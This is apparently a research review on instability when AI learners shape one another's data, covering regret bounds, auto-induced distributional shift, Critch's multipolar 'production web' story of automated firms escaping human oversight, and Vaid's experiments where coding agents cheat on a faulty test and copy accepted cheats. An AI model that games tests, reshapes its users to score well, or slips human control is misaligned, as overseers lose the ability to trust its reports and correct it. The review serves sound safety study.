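The argument therefore depends on feedback that accounts for all of a decision's consequences, including later ones. It also assumes that training behaves roughly as it would with a convex loss. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects a similar bound to hold, partly because any difficulty in training would hold back the aligned model as well as the unaligned one. Finally, the argument assumes that no AI system anywhere can corrupt the training process or seize resources faster than people can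 retrain that system. Even if these conditions hold, Christiano warns, a situation can deteriorate through many small steps that people don't understand.

### When every learner gets a perfect signal

In pair A, two firms that forecast a share price both start by predicting a rise of 10 cents, and the price rises by 16. Each firm learns that its forecast was exactly 6 cents too low and corrects it in full, but the next forecasts are 6.6 cents too low, and the ones after that 7.26. In pair B, the models move in a growing cycle. Both pairs get error-free feedback every round, so accurate feedback is not enough to make coupled learners stable.

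Pair A isn't a counterexample to Christiano's argument, because the firms don't train on the signal he describes. Their signal measures how far the forecast missed. His would also include the forecast's effect on the price and, through the price, on the other firm's next model, so it would penalise a forecast that pushed the pair further out. But to compute such a signal, a firm would have to know how its rival's model responds to its own, which could take years of experiments to estimate. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute the true losses, since some become visible only years later. In practice, firms train on clicks, defaults and forecast errors.

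### A target that others keep moving

A single learner's data stop shifting once its model settles, unless the outside world changes. When several learners shape one another's data, one learner's data can keep shifting after its own model settles, because the others may still be changing. Suppose rivals' updates shift the right answer by 2 units a week, and a learner retrains each week on the previous week's data. It will always be 2 units behind. Retraining daily would cut the lag to about 0.3 units, but if the rivals respond to its model, they would also have to adapt to more frequent changes.

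The regret bound can hold while this happens, because it usually compares the learner with one fixed model. Suppose a rival's switching makes the right answer alternate between 1 and −1 each week. A learner that always answers 0 is wrong by 1 every week, but no fixed answer has a lower total squared error, so its regret is zero.

Christiano noticed the gap between a fixed target and a changing one but wasn't worried by it. He would accept a comparison with the single most competent aligned model at the end of training. This is fairly reasonable, because a capable model with fixed weights could read the recent record, notice the alternation and answer correctly. Reading the record would help much less if the rivals' movements were chaotic.

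### Which kinds of coupling does the remedy survive?

The table shows total squared forecast error, averaged over two learners that both start 10 units above their stable point. Each learner's response to its own model is 0.6.

| Links between the learners | Factor per round | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 25 | 25 |
| Reinforcing, 0.1 each | 0.70 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
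| Reinforcing, 0.3 each | 0.90 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Reinforcing, 0.5 each (pair A) | 1.10 | 27 | 65,600 |
| Opposed, 0.9 each (pair B) | 1.08 | 2,170 | 1.46 million |
| Pair B, both taking half steps | 0.92 | 505 | 616 |

Continued retraining works in the first three rows and the last, where the total excess loss levels off. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved more generally that if the reflexivity matrix has a spectral radius below one and the losses are smooth, the total stays below a fixed limit however many rounds the learners run. This guarantee is stronger than a bound that grows as √T, but it assumes that every refit is exact.

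Total error falls as the reinforcing links strengthen, as long as the pair remains stable. Both learners' mistakes pull the data towards their forecasts, so with links of 0.3, forecasts that are 10 units from the stable point miss the actual outcome by only 1. The measured error is accurate, but it makes the learners look much closer to the stable point than they are. After ten rounds, pair A has accumulated about as much error as a learner with no links, so an operator who watched only the errors could easily miss that the pair's forecasts are running away from the stable point. Opposed coupling produces large errors from the start, which makes it easier to notice.

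An endless cycle may still be tolerable if errors do little harm and can be reversed. In the nine-learner cycle described earlier, the swings raised each learner's squared error by only about 1%. Farina and Perdomo's result about stable averages suits this low-stakes setting, because both concern only average performance.

Errors that are harmless one at a time may do harm together. Suppose 50 companies run software that schedules the charging of electric cars. Each controls 1% of a city's electricity demand, and the grid has 10% to spare. The grid can handle one company's mistake, but it fails if 11 companies retrain on the same prices and move their charging to the same hour. The low-stakes condition therefore has to hold for everything that can go wrong across all the learners between one round of retraining and the next.

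### When changing the data is an easy way to score well

Continued training on an accurate score can also reward a system for making its own task easier. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks gets the same credit for making its readers more predictable as for predicting their clicks better. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learners discover this strategy.

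In the simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best answer is always zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary gradient descent didn't learn to exploit this, because it reduces only the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Models that happened to make their own later predictions easier scored well and were copied.

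In the second test, each agent plays a game against its own past choices. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. The agents learned only from the current reward, so they should never have cooperated, but those in large populations often did. Even without a population, a simple form of Q-learning kept cooperating in three of five runs.

In a simulated news service where articles changed users' interests and loyalty, population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner but also changed users more. A company that keeps whichever model version performs best with live users selects models in a similar way and might get similar results.

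Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that any benefit from a learner's influence went to the next learner. The method mostly worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation. It also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, which isn't true of learners in a single market.

Competition might have a similar effect on its own. If two platforms share users, one that makes them more predictable also helps its rival and so gains less of an advantage. This remains a guess, because Krueger and colleagues studied only learners' effects on their own data.

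### Failures that belong to no single system

Retraining one system may not help if the pressure that shaped it would shape a replacement in the same way. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about a "production web", in which companies adopt software that automates management and those that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, people lose the ability to oversee or stop them, and production eventually uses up resources that humans need to survive. Critch gives two variations, one where engineers are automated before managers and one where banks adapt instead of being bypassed, and both end the same way.

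Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up. The six hedge funds from the last section are a similar small numerical case, since stopping one fund's retraining doesn't stabilise the other five. Critch wants developers to make individual systems safe and to reduce competitive pressure.

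These are stories, and Critch doesn't estimate how likely they are. They are also more about who chooses the training signal than about whether retraining converges. The companies in the story learned to maximise production because their training rewarded it. If all of them trained on a signal that included human welfare, the story would probably end differently, but a company that did so alone might lose business to the others.

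Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) address instability more directly in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They treat each learner's strategy as a quantity that changes according to its learning rule, and warn of runaway feedback, cycles, chaos and phase transitions. In a phase transition, a small change, such as the arrival of one more agent, abruptly changes the whole system's behavior. They also worry that many seemingly different agents might run on a few underlying models and so act the same way at once, as in the car-charging example.

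Hammond and colleagues have limited evidence for the dangers they list. They acknowledge that most research on these dynamics uses small, abstract games, and in early 2025 they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems. Their best-known real-world example is the 2010 flash crash, in which trading programs reacted to one another under fixed rules.

For safety-critical systems, they suggest that regulators could require pauses or a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold. For the most important of these systems, regulators might also limit the size and frequency of updates or control their timing. These measures resemble the remedies in the last section and would likewise work better against some kinds of coupling than others.

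### Do large models retrain often enough for this to matter?

Developers of large AI models can reasonably reply to these worries that they choose their training data, and that choosing it carefully weakens the links to rivals' models. They also usually test new versions before releasing them, so they can block a version that has become worse, and people can pause a model that misbehaves.

These safeguards have gaps when several developers update their models. A test before release measures the new version against rivals' current models, so it can't show what will happen after the rivals retrain. Infrequent releases give people more time to notice a problem, but they don't make the swings smaller. Pausing one model can remove the influence that was keeping another stable, as in pair C.

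Much depends on whether models keep training after release. In mid-2026, researchers were still arguing that they should. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) criticise training a system and then freezing it, which they think only delays the problem. They point out that recommenders, ride-hailing platforms and coding assistants continue to receive feedback that could train them. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a service that would update an agent's weights from its work in production, instead of in infrequent training sessions.

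Agents can also adapt without changing their weights, as *Learning on the Job* (2026) discusses. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares this approach with updating the weights. Methods that revise the model's instructions adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Online reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, adapted best when facts changed, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward. That sensitivity matters because continued retraining depends on an accurate signal to keep systems on track.

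Continuous training in deployment still looks more like a research proposal than a standard practice for large language models. The conditions for strong coupling through retraining are more common in recommendation, advertising and pricing, where many systems already update on fresh data.

### Agents that copy one another without retraining

Agents with fixed weights can still influence one another, because they can change their behaviour in response to what they read while working. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all using models with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Any agent that made the faulty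 test pass had therefore cheated.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Because these teams produced their own records, some of the difference might come from some problems being easier to cheat on. Other experiments avoided this by giving agents planted records. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

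The 44% is probably so high because the agents had read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 agents working alone cheat. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Accurate feedback gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Even when a cheat was correctly rejected, agents could still see in the record a method that passed the test. The timing of warnings also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

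Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. This is reinforcing coupling through a shared record instead of training data. A round lasts only as long as an attempt at the task, so people have far less time to step in than they would between model releases.

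The habit faded when the agents could no longer see the cheats. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

These experiments covered only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. He leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a shared memory or a training set. If it did, a habit that spread between agents in a few rounds could persist in the next version of the model.
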